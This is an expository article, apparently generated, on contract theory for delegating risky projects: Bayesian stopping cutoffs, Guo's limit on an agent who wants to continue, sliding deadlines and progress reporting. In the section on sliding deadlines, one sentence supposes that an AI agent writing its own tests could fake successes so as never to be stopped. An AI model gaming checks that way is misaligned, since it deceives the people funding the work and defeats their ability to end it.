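# Delegating a risky project to an agent who prefers to keep going

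## When to stop a project that may never succeed

Delegated experimentation is a topic in the economics of contracts. It concerns projects of unknown quality that one party pays for and another runs, such as research by a drug company's team, a start-up funded by an investor, or a scientist's grant-funded work. In economists' terms, the principal owns the project, bears its cost and sets the rules, while the agent runs the project and knows more about it. The principal is usually called "she" and the agent "he"; an AI agent is "it".

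A project that may never succeed can keep failing without any one failure proving it hopeless. A team that has found nothing in six months may find something in the seventh. At some point the chance of success becomes too small to justify the cost of continuing, but principal and agent often disagree about when that is. To understand the disagreement, it helps to start with a simpler case in which one person pays all the costs, collects all the rewards and has all the available information.

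### How belief falls while nothing happens

The standard model of a project that may never succeed is the exponential bandit. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) uses it to study several experimenters who watch one another's results, each hoping that the others will do the costly testing. The one-person version is enough here.

"Bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and this one has two arms. The safe arm pays a known amount, s, per unit of time. The risky arm is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A good arm produces successes at random times, at an average rate λ, and a bad arm never produces any. Resources that go to the risky arm cannot go to the safe one, so experimentation means giving up the safe payoff while the quality of the risky arm is still unknown. Keller and colleagues have in mind health authorities that must choose between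 an established drug and a new one, which may be much better or hardly better than a placebo, and oil companies that can drill an old field or a virgin site.

The person starts with a belief p₀, the probability she gives to the project's being good. Suppose t months pass with no success. A bad project produces that silence for certain. A good one produces it with probability e^(−λt), because the waiting time for a first success follows an exponential distribution (hence the model's name). Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

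p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

The same rule is simpler in odds, the probability of "good" divided by the probability of "bad". After t months without a success, the odds are multiplied by e^(−λt). Suppose λ = 0.5 a month, so that a good project takes two months on average to produce its first success, and the prior belief that the project is good is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Without a success, the belief falls to 0.38 after one month, 0.27 after two and 0.18 after three, but it never reaches zero. A success at any time raises it to 1, since a bad project cannot produce one.

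The analysis depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a single success proves the project is good. Keller and colleagues present this as a limiting case. In their model a bad drug cures nobody, whereas real patients on a placebo sometimes recover. The second is that news, when it comes, is good, as in the search for a new drug. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey by Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), contrasts this with the opposite case, where costly breakdowns reveal that a project is bad. With an ageing pipeline, for example, each month without a breakdown raises the belief that the project is good.

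### The cutoff belief

Let g be the average monthly payoff of a good project, which is the rate λ times the worth of each success. At belief p the project pays gp on average and the safe arm pays s, so the project pays more today as long as p is above s/g. The benefit-cost ratio, η = (g − s)/s, is the net gain from running a good project divided by what the person gives up to run it. In terms of η, the break-even belief s/g is 1/(1 + η).

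Somebody who stopped at break-even would stop too early. The best policy is to continue until the belief has fallen to a lower figure, the cutoff belief:

p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η)

Here r is the discount rate, the rate at which later payoffs lose value. At r = 0.1 a month, a payoff one month away is worth about 90 per cent as much as the same payoff now.

The cutoff is the belief at which the income lost by continuing equals the expected gain from a success. At a belief p below break-even, staying with the project loses s − gp per month in income. A success arrives at rate λp and would permanently raise income from s to g, a gain worth (g − s)/r today. If no success comes, a person already at the cutoff stops, having lost only the income of that last moment. Solving s − gp = λp(g − s)/r for p, and writing the answer in terms of η, gives the formula above.

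The cutoff lies below break-even because continuing also provides information. Hörner and Skrzypacz call this the option value of learning. The person accepts a loss for a while because a success would show that she should stay, and she can leave if none arrives. The more patient she is, the lower the cutoff. It is close to break-even for a very impatient person (large r), who puts little value on the later gains from information, and approaches zero for a very patient one. Money already spent doesn't affect the decision. Earlier months matter only through their results, which her belief already reflects.

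Now suppose η = 1, with λ and r as before, so that the safe arm pays 1 a month and a good project pays 2. The project breaks even at a belief of 0.5, and the cutoff is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.143. At the cutoff, the person gives up 1 − 2 × 0.143 = 0.714 a month by continuing. Her chance of a success is 0.5 × 0.143 = 0.0714 a month, and a success is worth an extra 1 a month for ever, which has a present value of 10 at r = 0.1. Her expected gain is therefore 0.0714 × 10 = 0.714 a month, which equals what she gives up.

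She runs the project until enough months have passed without a success to bring her odds from their starting point down to the cutoff. A belief of 0.143 is odds of 1 to 6, so starting from even odds, this takes ln(6)/0.5 = 3.6 months. Because she began exactly at break-even, every day after the first brings an expected loss in current income, which she accepts for the chance of finding out whether the project can succeed.

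She will sometimes abandon a good project, because one good project in six goes 3.6 months without success. The only way to avoid this error altogether is never to stop, which means continuing bad projects indefinitely.

### Two parties with different stakes

Suppose one party owns the project, another runs it, and they differ only in η. *Dynamic delegation of experimentation* (Guo, 2016) models this difference, with an agent who values successes more than the principal does, relative to what each gives up. Guo mentions several possible reasons. The principal's resources may be expensive. The project may also be only one of her many responsibilities, so that its success benefits her moderately, while for the agent it also means a better career. An agent who spends someone else's budget will often have this stronger preference for success.

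If both knew the project's quality, they would agree about it, since each prefers to run a good project and to drop a bad one. They disagree only about how long to go on in doubt. A higher η means a lower cutoff, and a lower cutoff takes longer to reach. With η = 3 for the agent, the example looks like this:

| | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost ratio η | 1 | 3 |
| Belief at which the project breaks even today | 0.5 | 0.25 |
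| Cutoff belief p* | 0.143 | 0.053 |
| Months without success before stopping (prior 0.5) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Chance of abandoning a good project | 1 in 6 | 1 in 18 |

The difference between the two stopping times, 2.2 months, has a simple formula:

ln(η_agent / η_principal) / λ

Each party would stop when the odds fall to r/((λ + r)η). The agent's η is three times the principal's, so the agent's cutoff odds are a third of the principal's. The extra time is how long it takes, without a success, for the odds to fall from the principal's cutoff to the agent's. It doesn't depend on the discount rate or the prior. From a prior of 0.8, the principal would stop at 6.4 months and the agent at 8.6, again 2.2 months apart.

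The formula has one exception. If the project starts out so unpromising that the principal would never begin it, the agent may still want to run it briefly. At a prior of 0.1, the principal would not start the project, but the agent would want to run it for 1.4 months.

The gap between the parties' preferred stopping times depends heavily on λ, the rate at which a good project succeeds. With the same threefold difference in stakes, the gap grows from 2.2 months to 22 if a good project takes twenty months on average to succeed. When even good projects succeed slowly, a modest difference in what the parties want leads to a long disagreement about when to stop.

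Guo shows that a party's gain over the safe arm, measured in units of s, depends only on the prior p₀, η, the discounted share of resources that goes into the project if it is good, and the share that goes into it if it is bad. The gain is p₀η times the "good" share minus (1 − p₀) times the "bad" share. When the run ends at 3.6 months, the shares are 0.884 and 0.301, and the principal's gain is 0.5 × 0.884 − 0.5 × 0.301 = 0.29. When it ends at 5.8 months, as the agent prefers, the shares are 0.969 and 0.439, and her gain falls to 0.26. If the project never stops, both shares are 1 and her gain is zero.

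She loses about a tenth of the project's value to her if it runs two months too long, and all of it if it never stops. The agent loses about a twentieth of his gain if she makes him stop at 3.6 months. These figures are for one set of parameters, and the losses grow with the difference in η. But small errors near the best stopping time cause only small losses, because the last weeks of a run are by construction almost worth their cost.

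### What counts as a bias toward continuing

An agent "prefers to keep going", or has a bias toward continuing, if he continues when the belief is below the principal's cutoff. In the example, he does this only between month 3.6 and month 5.8. Before month 3.6, he does what the principal would do in his place.

A long run therefore does not prove that the agent is biased. An unbiased agent (η = 1, like the principal) who has good reason to start from a belief of 0.8 runs the project for 6.4 months without a success. That is longer than the biased agent who starts from 0.5, and the principal would endorse every month of it. If the prior stays at 0.5 but the principal is more patient, with r = 0.01 instead of 0.1, she would wait 7.9 months herself. To judge whether someone should have stopped a project that has gone half a year without a success, an outsider also needs to know the prior, the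 rate at which good projects succeed, and the principal's stakes.

Economists often judge a stopping time by whether it is efficient, meaning best for both parties taken together, rather than by the principal's preference alone. If principal and agent give up equal amounts to run the project, their joint η is 2 and their joint stopping time is 5.0 months. By that benchmark, the agent's 5.8 months is too long (over-experimentation) and the principal's 3.6 months is too short (under-experimentation). An organisation that continues failing projects too long by the principal's benchmark can therefore be stopping them too early by the joint one.

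The interests of principal and agent can also differ for reasons other than a difference in η, as two well-known models show. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies an agent who does not care whether the project succeeds. Working on it costs him effort, and the model involves moral hazard, meaning that the principal cannot observe the agent's effort or use of funds. The agent would do nothing without pay, so the principal's difficulty is to get enough experimentation out of him. In *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005), the agent is an entrepreneur who can divert an investor's money to himself. He wants the funding to continue and cares less about whether any experiments take place. Success may even be unwelcome to him, because it ends the funding.

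The three agents do not share a single bias. Guo's agent wants to run more tests than the principal would fund, while the idle agent and the diverting agent may run fewer than she has funded. To an outsider, all three cases can look like a project that has gone on for a long time without result.

Adverse selection arises when the agent knows something relevant before the contract begins. In Halac and colleagues' model he knows his own ability, and in Guo's he knows how promising the project is. Moral hazard can also give the agent private knowledge during the project. Bergemann and Hege point out that when the investor cannot see how the money is spent, an entrepreneur who diverts it knows that the project has not been tested, while the investor takes the lack of success for a failed test and becomes less confident in the project.

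A principal's options depend on her commitment, meaning her ability to bind herself in advance to a rule she may later want to break. Guo's model and the model of Halac and colleagues both assume full commitment. In Bergemann and Hege's main model, the investor instead decides anew each period whether to give the entrepreneur more money.

Guo's case isolates the wish to continue most cleanly. The principal sees everything the agent does and every success, and payments between them are ruled out, so only the agent's starting belief is hidden. The agent can still gain by exaggerating it. Suppose the principal asks him how promising the project looks and applies her own cutoff to his answer. An agent whose true belief is 0.5 wants 5.8 months, but she would grant him 3.6. If he claims 0.75, she grants him 5.8, because the claim triples the odds and so exactly offsets his η being three times hers.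 She cannot tell this claim from an honest report by an agent who believes 0.75, who would himself want more than 5.8 months.

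## The best limit on an agent who wants to continue too long

The principal in that example cannot rely on what the agent tells her, but she can limit what he does. Guo works out which limit is best for her. The only thing she doesn't know is the agent's prior belief in the project, which Guo calls his type and writes as θ. She knows how common each type is among possible agents.

Suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the other numbers stay the same, with η at 1 for the principal and 3 for the agent. Without a success, the principal would stop the least promising project (θ = 0.2) after 0.8 months and the most promising (θ = 0.8) after 6.4 months. The agent would want to continue 2.2 months longer in each case, until 3.0 and 8.6 months.

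### Asking the agent what he believes

If the principal asks the agent for θ and applies her own cutoff to the answer, he can get exactly the run he wants by reporting triple his true odds, as in the earlier example. This works for any belief up to 0.57. Above that, tripling the odds would imply a belief higher than 0.8, which the principal knows is impossible, so the agent claims 0.8 and gets 6.4 months.

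Optimists get longer runs, so a pessimist gains by claiming to be more hopeful than he is, and no agent gains by claiming to be less hopeful. The principal could correct for this by dividing the reported odds by three, but an agent who expected that would multiply his true odds by nine instead of three. In effect, she has let every agent decide for himself when to stop, up to a limit of 6.4 months.

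### Every plan comes down to two numbers

A rule could be much more complicated than a stopping time. The principal could put half the resources into the project for a year, end it after the second success, or use all the resources until the first success and a fixed fraction afterwards. Guo first shows that two numbers are enough to compare all such plans.

These are the two shares already used to work out the principal's gain: w₁, the discounted share of resources that goes into the project if it is good, and w₀, the share that goes in if it is bad. With θ as the prior, a party's gain over the safe arm, in units of s, is

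θηw₁ − (1 − θ)w₀

Apart from discounting, a month's resources bring the same expected net gain in a good project whenever they are spent, before or after a success, and the same loss in a bad one. Each party therefore cares only about how much a plan spends, after discounting, if the project is good and how much if it is bad.

For a plan that stops after τ months without a success, and otherwise continues forever, w₁ = 1 − e^(−(λ+r)τ) and w₀ = 1 − e^(−rτ). Both rise with τ. In the example, w₀ is 0.11 when w₁ is 0.5, 0.32 when w₁ is 0.9, and 0.54 when w₁ is 0.99. Raising w₁ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds twice as much spending on bad projects as raising it from 0 to 0.5. This is why both parties stop at some point, however much they would like never to miss a good project.

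Each plan can be drawn as a point on a graph, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₀ on the vertical axis. The stopping times form a curve that sags between the bottom left corner, where the project never starts, and the top right corner, where it never stops. No plan lies below this curve. Plans along the top edge never give up while there is no success, but cut the project back once a success arrives. The worst of these drops the project at its first success, so it spends all the resources on a bad project and only a sixth of them on a good one. The principal can choose between plans at random, which makes every point between the curve and the other edges available. The set of available points is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

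Each party wants a high w₁ and a low w₀, so each would choose a point on the curve of stopping times. They disagree about how much extra w₀ to accept per unit of extra w₁, which is η times the odds, ηθ/(1 − θ). Only this product affects how a party ranks plans, so an agent with η = 3 and odds of 1 to 4 ranks all plans exactly as a principal with η = 1 and odds of 3 to 4 would. In this model, a bias toward continuing affects choices in the same way as too much optimism.

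### The cutoff rule

Because the principal can commit herself, she loses nothing by offering a menu with one plan for each type, provided that each type likes his own plan best. Her problem is to choose the pairs w₁(θ) and w₀(θ) that give her the highest average gain over all types, subject to this requirement for every pair of types θ and θ′:

[η_agent θ/(1 − θ)] w₁(θ) − w₀(θ) ≥ [η_agent θ/(1 − θ)] w₁(θ′) − w₀(θ′)

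The left side is what an agent of type θ gets from his own plan, and the right side is what he would get by claiming to be θ′. Adding this inequality to the one for θ′ claiming to be θ shows that the more hopeful type must have at least as high a w₁. This alone isn't a problem for the principal, who also wants promising projects to run longer.

Guo proves that the best menu is the cutoff rule under a condition discussed below. Types up to some θ* choose their own plans, and all higher types get the plan that θ* would choose. The principal can implement this rule by setting a single limit on how long the project may run without a success and letting the agent stop earlier.

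To find θ*, consider what happens if she raises the limit by a day. Agents who would stop before the limit anyway aren't affected. All the others run a day longer. She cannot tell these others apart, so she should treat them as one project whose prior is their average belief, m. The limit is right when it equals the time she would choose for a project with prior m. Since the agent's η is three times hers, this means

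3θ*/(1 − θ*) = m/(1 − m)

With beliefs spread evenly up to 0.8, m lies halfway between θ* and 0.8. If θ* were 0.2, the left side would be 0.75 and the right side 1, so the limit would be too strict. If θ* were 0.4, the left side would be 2 and the right side 1.5, so the limit would be too loose. The two sides are equal at θ* = 0.28, where m is 0.54. An agent of type 0.28 would choose to run the project for 3.9 months, so that is the limit for every agent.

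| Agent's belief θ | Months the principal wants | Months the agent wants | Months under the cutoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.28 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.40 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.54 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.70 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.80 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 3.9 |

Only about one agent in seven has a belief below 0.28 and stops on his own. The limit stops all the others. Agents with beliefs below 0.54 experiment for longer than the principal wants, and those with higher beliefs stop sooner than she wants. The switch comes at m because the limit is set to the time she would choose for that belief. At θ = 0.8, the limit ends the run almost two and a half months before she would. By then, one good project in seven has had no success and is abandoned, compared with one in twenty-four if she chose when to stop.

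The limit restricts only the agents with more promising projects and leaves those with the poorest projects completely free. The principal would do better not to start the poorest projects, since her gain is −0.04 with an agent whose belief is 0.2 and negative for every belief below about 0.26. But as long as she sets a single limit and leaves the agent free below it, she can shorten the run of the agent whose belief is 0.2 only by lowering the limit below 3.0 months for everyone. She would then lose more on the good projects than she gained on the poor ones.

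Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a simpler problem with the same solution, which goes back to 1984 work by the economist Bengt Holmström. An agent knows a number t, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants him to choose an action equal to t, he prefers t + b, and each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they prefer. The best rule is to let him choose anything up to 1 − b. If b is 0.1, agents with t below 0.8 choose t + 0.1 and the rest choose 0.9. The cap is again the action the principal would want for the average agent it restricts, since 0.9 is the midpoint between 0.8 and 1. If the agent instead wants to act too early, the best rule sets a floor instead of a cap.

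### How much the limit is worth to her

The two-number formula makes it easy to compare the cutoff rule with the principal's other options. Her average gains over all types, in the same units as before, are as follows.

| What the principal does | Her average gain |
|---|---|
| Knows θ and chooses the stopping time herself | 0.310 |
| Sets a limit of 3.9 months and lets the agent stop earlier | 0.293 |
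| Ignores the agent and runs every project for 3.6 months | 0.291 |
| Asks for θ and applies her own cutoff to the answer | 0.285 |
| Sets no limit | 0.282 |

With the cutoff rule, the principal gets about 94 per cent of what she would get if she knew as much as the agent. She would do almost as well by ignoring him and running every project for the time that suits the average belief of 0.5. Knowing what the agent knows would add 0.019 to her payoff, and the cutoff rule recovers less than a tenth of that. Asking the agent and believing him is worse for her than not consulting him. Most of the benefit in this example comes from having a sensible limit at all.

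Under Guo's result, the freedom she should allow ranges from almost complete to none, depending on how far their stakes differ. If the agent's η were 1.5 instead of 3, the same calculation would give θ* = 0.62 and a limit of 5.4 months, and about 70 per cent of agents would stop by choice before then. If his η were 4 or more, even the agent with the poorest project would want at least 3.6 months, and the best rule would be to run every project for 3.6 months regardless of what he knows.

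To set the limit exactly, the principal needs to know both values of η, the success rate, the discount rate and how common each type is. Mistakes about these need not reduce her gain much. A limit of 4.9 months, one month too long, would lower her gain from 0.293 to 0.290, and a limit of 2.9 months, one month too short, would lower it to 0.286. In this example, setting the limit a month too long does less harm than setting it a month too short.

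*Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops the assumption that the principal knows how common each type is. In one case, she still gives the agent a range of actions with an upper limit, but she draws the limit at random.

### Why a finer menu does not help, and when it does

The cutoff rule treats an agent whose belief is 0.3 the same as one whose belief is 0.8, although the principal would like their runs to differ by more than four months. One would expect a better-designed menu to separate them.

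The principal has few ways to deter a pessimist from claiming to be an optimist. She could offer a longer run and cut the project back after its first success, but this would deter an optimist more than a pessimist, because the optimist thinks a success is more likely.

Leaving a gap in the permitted stopping times would make her slightly worse off than the plain limit. Suppose she keeps the limit of 3.9 months but forbids stopping between 3.0 and 3.9. Agents with beliefs below 0.28, who would have stopped somewhere in between, must now choose 3.0 or 3.9. Those below 0.236 choose 3.0, which is better for her, but the rest choose 3.9, and they are the larger group. Each added week also hurts her more than a saved week helps, because the belief is lower in the later weeks.

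This result depends on how common each type is. Guo's slides on the model state a condition under which no menu can do better than the cutoff rule. For every θ up to θ*,

η_agent/(η_agent − η_principal) ≥ (3θ − 1) − [f′(θ)/f(θ)] θ(1 − θ)

where f is the density of types, which measures how common beliefs near θ are, and f′ is its slope. In the example the left side is 3/2. The density is flat, so f′ is zero and the right side is 3θ − 1, which is negative for every type up to 0.28. The condition holds with plenty of room. It holds more easily when the two parties' stakes are close, because the left side then becomes very large.

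It fails when the density falls steeply, so that pessimistic agents greatly outnumber slightly more optimistic ones. For example, at θ = 0.25 the density would have to fall by more than about 9 per cent for each 0.01 rise in the belief. A gap can then be worthwhile, because most of the agents inside it move down and few move up.

In an extreme case, replacing a simple limit with a choice of two durations turns the principal's loss on pessimistic agents into a gain. Suppose half of the agents have a belief of 0.2 and the other half have a belief of 0.8. The best simple limit is 6.4 months. Hopeful agents continue until then, as the principal wants, but pessimists stop at 3.0 months, and she loses 0.041 with each of them. If she instead offers only a choice between 1.2 and 6.4 months, the pessimist can't have the 3.0 months he would like best, so he takes 1.2, which he prefers to 6.4. She gains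 0.012 with him, close to the 0.015 she would get by choosing for him herself, and the hopeful agent still takes 6.4 months.

A principal who faces a few distinct kinds of project may therefore do better by offering a short pilot and a long programme than by setting one limit and letting the agent choose freely below it. If the agents' beliefs vary smoothly, the plain limit is hard to improve on. Guo's condition is sufficient for the cutoff rule to be best, and it applies well beyond the simple model used here. The slides extend the result to projects where one success is encouraging but not conclusive.

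The agent's only private information in this model is also what he knows at the start. After that, both parties see the same successes and failures. Guo lists unequal learning as a topic for future work. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) studies a version of it in which the agent starts out as uninformed as the principal, then privately learns how profitable the project is. The best scheme there includes delays, while Guo's rule does not.

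### When the principal can pay

So far the principal has had no money to offer. If she can pay the agent, she can also deal with the pessimists by paying them to stop earlier. Take the agent who believes 0.2, and suppose both parties give up the same amount, s, to run the project. He would stop at 3.0 months. If he stopped at 2.2 months instead, he would lose 0.012 and she would gain 0.029, so any payment between those amounts would make both better off. Near his preferred stopping time, he loses very little by stopping earlier, while she saves weeks that she considers badly spent. Paying him to stop at 0.8 months would not be worthwhile, since he would lose 0.125 and she would gain only 0.055.

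The difficulty is that other agents can claim a payment meant for one. Suppose she also offers to pay the agent who believes 0.28 to stop at 3.1 months instead of 3.9. The agent who believes 0.2 would have stopped at 3.0 months without payment, but he can now claim to be the more hopeful agent, run the project for a few more days and collect the money. This extra pay, which he gets because of what only he knows, is called an information rent. Each time she pays for an earlier stop, the next one becomes more expensive.

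Guo analyses this version with limited liability, the rule that the agent cannot be made to pay the principal. The contract then sets a payment scheme and a project plan for each type, and the stopping times differ from those of the cutoff rule. Limited liability matters because payments from the agent would be a better test of what he believes. If he had to pay for every extra month, only an agent with real confidence would ask for a long run. A scientist on a grant or an employee on a salary can rarely make such payments. Halac and colleagues, whose agent works only for pay, do not impose limited liability, so their principal can make the agent bear part of the cost of failure.

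## Deadlines that progress extends

In the running example, the 3.9-month limit no longer applies after the first success, because a success in that model proves that the project is good. Most real successes are weaker evidence, so the principal has to decide how much more time to allow after each one.

### The notional belief

Guo implements the limit with a notional belief that the principal can calculate without asking the agent anything. It starts at θ*, the prior of the most optimistic agent whom the rule does not constrain (0.28 in the example). She then updates it by Bayes' rule, so it falls while no success arrives and rises when one does. While it is above the agent's own cutoff belief, 0.053, he may continue or stop. When it reaches the cutoff, he must stop.

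Hardly any agent holds this notional belief. If an agent began at 0.2, his belief is always lower than the notional one, so it reaches 0.053 first and he stops voluntarily after 3.0 months. An agent who began at 0.6 is always more optimistic than the notional belief implies. When the notional belief reaches 0.053, at 3.9 months, his own is still 0.175, and he would like to continue for another 2.7 months.

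The notional belief falls only as fast as the agent uses the project's resources. If he puts half of them into the project for a month, he uses up half a month of his limit. The limit is therefore a budget of 3.9 months of work at full scale.

### How much time a success earns

Suppose a good project produces successes at rate λ₁ and a bad one at a lower rate, λ₀. A success is λ₁/λ₀ times as likely to arrive if the project is good, so it multiplies the odds by that ratio. Time without a success still lowers the odds, but more slowly than before, because good and bad projects now differ less in how often they succeed. After t months and n successes,

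odds(t) = odds(0) × (λ₁/λ₀)ⁿ × e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)t)

The deadline is the time at which these odds reach the agent's cutoff. Taking logarithms and solving for t shows that each success moves the deadline later by

ln(λ₁/λ₀) / (λ₁ − λ₀)

With success rates of 0.5 and 0.1 a month, each success extends the deadline by ln(5)/0.4, or about four months. Guo calls this a sliding deadline. If the deadline starts at month 6, a success in month 2 moves it to month 10, and another in month 9 moves it to month 14. The project ends then if there are no more successes.

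The formula doesn't contain the prior, the discount rate or either party's stakes. A success moves the principal's own preferred stopping time by the same four months, so the parties disagree about when to stop by as much as before. A success in the first week adds as much time as one on the day before the deadline.

Each success extends the deadline by four months, so a project must average about one success every four months to stay ahead of it. A good project succeeds every two months on average and a bad one every ten, so a bad project always runs out of time eventually. If the deadline starts at six months, a bad project lasts ten months on average, and about one good project in eleven also runs out of time after a long unlucky spell.

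The extension is longer when a success is stronger evidence that the project is good. If a bad project succeeded only once in a hundred months, each success would extend the deadline by eight months. As λ₀ approaches zero, the extension grows without limit, which is why a single success was enough in the original example.

Because the principal only counts successes, a fake success extends the deadline by the same four months as a real one. The rate λ₀ already includes honest flukes, but not faked results. Suppose fakes turn up once in ten months on average, whether the project is good or bad. The principal then sees 0.6 successes a month from a good project and 0.2 from a bad one, so each success should extend the deadline by ln(3)/0.4, or 2.7 months. She can make this correction only if she knows how often the agent cheats. An agent who can produce a fake whenever the deadline is near never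 has to stop. An AI agent that also writes its own tests might be able to do this. Guo's model leaves out faked successes.

Guo advises letting a project continue past its deadline only if it has shown successes. The slides cite Google Wave, a well-funded and much-publicised product that Google cancelled in August 2010 because it had not reached the goal the company's executives had set. This is an example of a firm enforcing a deadline, but it can't show whether the deadline was the right length.

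### Why the principal doesn't want to break the rule

A rule is time-consistent if the principal still wants to keep it when the moment comes to apply it. Guo proves that the cutoff rule is time-consistent under the same condition that makes it the best rule. This is surprising at first, because a principal who ignored the agent in the running example would stop every project at 3.6 months. Under the cutoff rule the project may still be running then, and one would expect her to want to stop it.

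The least hopeful agents leave from month 3.0 onwards, so an agent still running the project after that must have started with a higher prior. The agent's decision to continue is therefore good news about the project and partly offsets the bad news from the lack of success.

| Months without a success | Lowest prior among agents still running | Principal's belief in the project | Her belief if she ignored who had stopped |
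|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3.6 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.143 |
| 3.9 | 0.28 | 0.143 | 0.124 |

The principal's belief stays above her cutoff of 0.143 until it reaches the cutoff exactly at the deadline. This happens because she set the deadline to suit the average of the agents it restricts, and those are the only agents left at 3.9 months. She therefore takes control back just when she wants the project to end.

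She has no reason to interfere at other times either. If an agent stops at 3.5 months, he reveals that his belief has fallen to 0.053, far below her cutoff, so she also wants the project to end. If a success arrives, both want to continue.

Other rules work only if the principal keeps her word. For example, she might offer a choice between a 1.2-month pilot and a 6.4-month programme to an agent whose prior is either 0.2 or 0.8. An agent who chooses the pilot reveals that his prior is 0.2, and she would then want to stop him at 0.8 months. If he expected that, he would choose the long programme, which is worth 0.210 to him, compared with 0.169 for the shortened pilot.

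In other models, a principal who can't commit lets projects run longer. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study a sponsor whose contractor reports setbacks. The sponsor's best response to a late setback is to choose randomly between cancelling the project and extending it. If she can't commit to choosing randomly, she gives the contractor more time.

### When only the agent sees the progress

The principal often can't see whether the agent has made progress. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study a project that needs two breakthroughs, such as finding a drug compound and then showing that it works. Only the agent sees the first breakthrough, and he can't prove it to the principal. Everyone sees the second, which completes the project. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners said they had come across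 false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

Their agent has a different bias from Guo's. He gets nothing from success except what the principal pays him, and he can divert the project's funds for a private benefit of φ a month, during which no breakthrough can arrive. He also has limited liability. Both parties know that the project is good, so a principal who ran it herself would continue until it succeeded. She sets a deadline only because each extra month gives the agent another chance to divert money, so she has to pay him more to make honest work as attractive as diverting it.

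A single fixed deadline works badly here because, as it approaches, an agent who hasn't made the first breakthrough gives up and diverts the money. He would need two breakthroughs in the time left, and over a short period, halving the time roughly halves what he can divert but cuts his chance of two breakthroughs to about a quarter. The principal could ask for a progress report and cancel the project if the agent admitted he had made none, but then an agent without a breakthrough would claim one and divert the money until the deadline.

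Green and Taylor's solution starts with a soft deadline. Until then, the principal guarantees funding and needs no reports. At the soft deadline, she asks the agent whether he has made the first breakthrough. If he says yes, she gives him a short, fixed time to finish. If he says no, she puts the project on probation and may cancel it at random, at a constant rate, until he reports a breakthrough. If he reports one before she cancels, he gets the same short time to finish.

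An agent without a breakthrough gains nothing by claiming one, because probation lasts as long on average as the time the claim would get him, and he could divert the same amount either way. An agent with a breakthrough prefers to report it, because he has a good chance of finishing in a short time and doesn't want to risk a random cancellation.

Random cancellation is better for the principal than a fixed end to probation because an agent who needs two breakthroughs is very unlikely to make both in a short time. If each takes two months on average, he has a 9 per cent chance of making both in one month and a 26 per cent chance in two. If a coin toss decides whether he gets no time or two months, his chance of success is therefore 13 per cent, although the average time is the same as with a fixed month.

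Suppose the project costs 1 a month, the finished product is worth 12, and the agent enjoys half of whatever he diverts. Green and Taylor's equations then give a soft deadline of 3.8 months and a further 2.9 months to finish after a report of progress. During probation, the principal cancels at a rate of 0.34 a month. An agent who starts probation without a breakthrough has a 59 per cent chance of making one before she cancels. If he does, he has a 77 per cent chance of finishing in time.

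In Guo's model, a success extends the deadline, whereas here a reported breakthrough replaces the risk of cancellation with a fixed date. Extensions become useful again if the principal can see progress for herself. In *Execution v Training*, where the agent can also shirk, she can extend the deadline after observing a milestone.

Green and Taylor also find that the principal gains by making reports slightly burdensome for the agent, for example by requiring paperwork. This discourages false claims and doesn't burden an agent who finishes before the soft deadline. She would do worse if she prevented the agent from seeing his own progress. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly sets random deadlines, but they note that grant agencies are often vague about what happens when a progress report is late, which leaves grantees with similar uncertainty.

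*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen 2022) models an expert who knows more than the firm about a project of uncertain scope and would like to prolong his employment. His preference is closer to the bias of Guo's agent, but the firm can pay him. The best contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that shrink as the deadline approaches. If the firm can also learn about the project from its output, the deadline is hard at first and becomes softer as performance declines. In Guo's sliding deadline, by contrast, a success earns the same extension at every stage.

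### Promising to stop at the first acceptable result

*Delegating Innovation Projects with Deadline* (Rahmani and Ramachandran, 2021) examines whether a client should promise to end a project as soon as she has an acceptable solution. A provider, such as a design agency, delivers one solution per round until a deadline. The client pays a fixed fee only if she gets an acceptable solution. Under a committed policy, she takes the first acceptable solution and ends the project. Under a flexible policy, she may ask for more rounds and choose the best result.

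Firms differ in whether they commit to accepting the first workable design. Xerox promised to accept the first design for fax hardware from its supplier Jetfax that passed its tests. PayPal's contract with Workstage, which designed an office for it, let PayPal request new designs even after it had workable ones.

The provider tends to postpone effort because he can always try harder in the last round, not because he wants the project to continue for its own sake. If there were no deadline, or if his effort never changed, the client would always do at least as well with the flexible policy. When there is a deadline and he can adjust his effort, the committed policy can be better because it makes an early success worth more to him. Under the flexible policy, a provider who delivers an acceptable solution may have to work another round at his own expense for the same fee.

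This example has two rounds and uses Rahmani and Ramachandran's illustrative values. High effort gives an 80 per cent chance of an acceptable solution and costs the provider 2, while low effort gives 25 per cent and costs 0.4. The client pays 0.5 to evaluate each solution. The example also assumes that an acceptable solution is worth 10 to her on average and that the fee is 5. Under the committed policy, the provider makes a high effort from the start, and the client's expected profit is 4.2. Under the flexible policy, he makes a high effort only if the first round fails, and her expected profit is 3.6. She would have to raise the fee to about 6.1 to get high effort from the start under the flexible policy.

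The promise is not time-consistent, because four times in five the first acceptable solution is worth less than about 16, and the client would then rather ask for another round. She benefits from the promise only because she can't break it. Rahmani and Ramachandran find that the promise is worth making when the provider is highly capable and evaluation costs are moderate. If these costs are low, the extra rounds are worth more to her than the early effort the promise encourages. If they are high, she would rarely ask for another round anyway, so the provider works equally hard with or without the promise.

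### When the agent pays and can walk away

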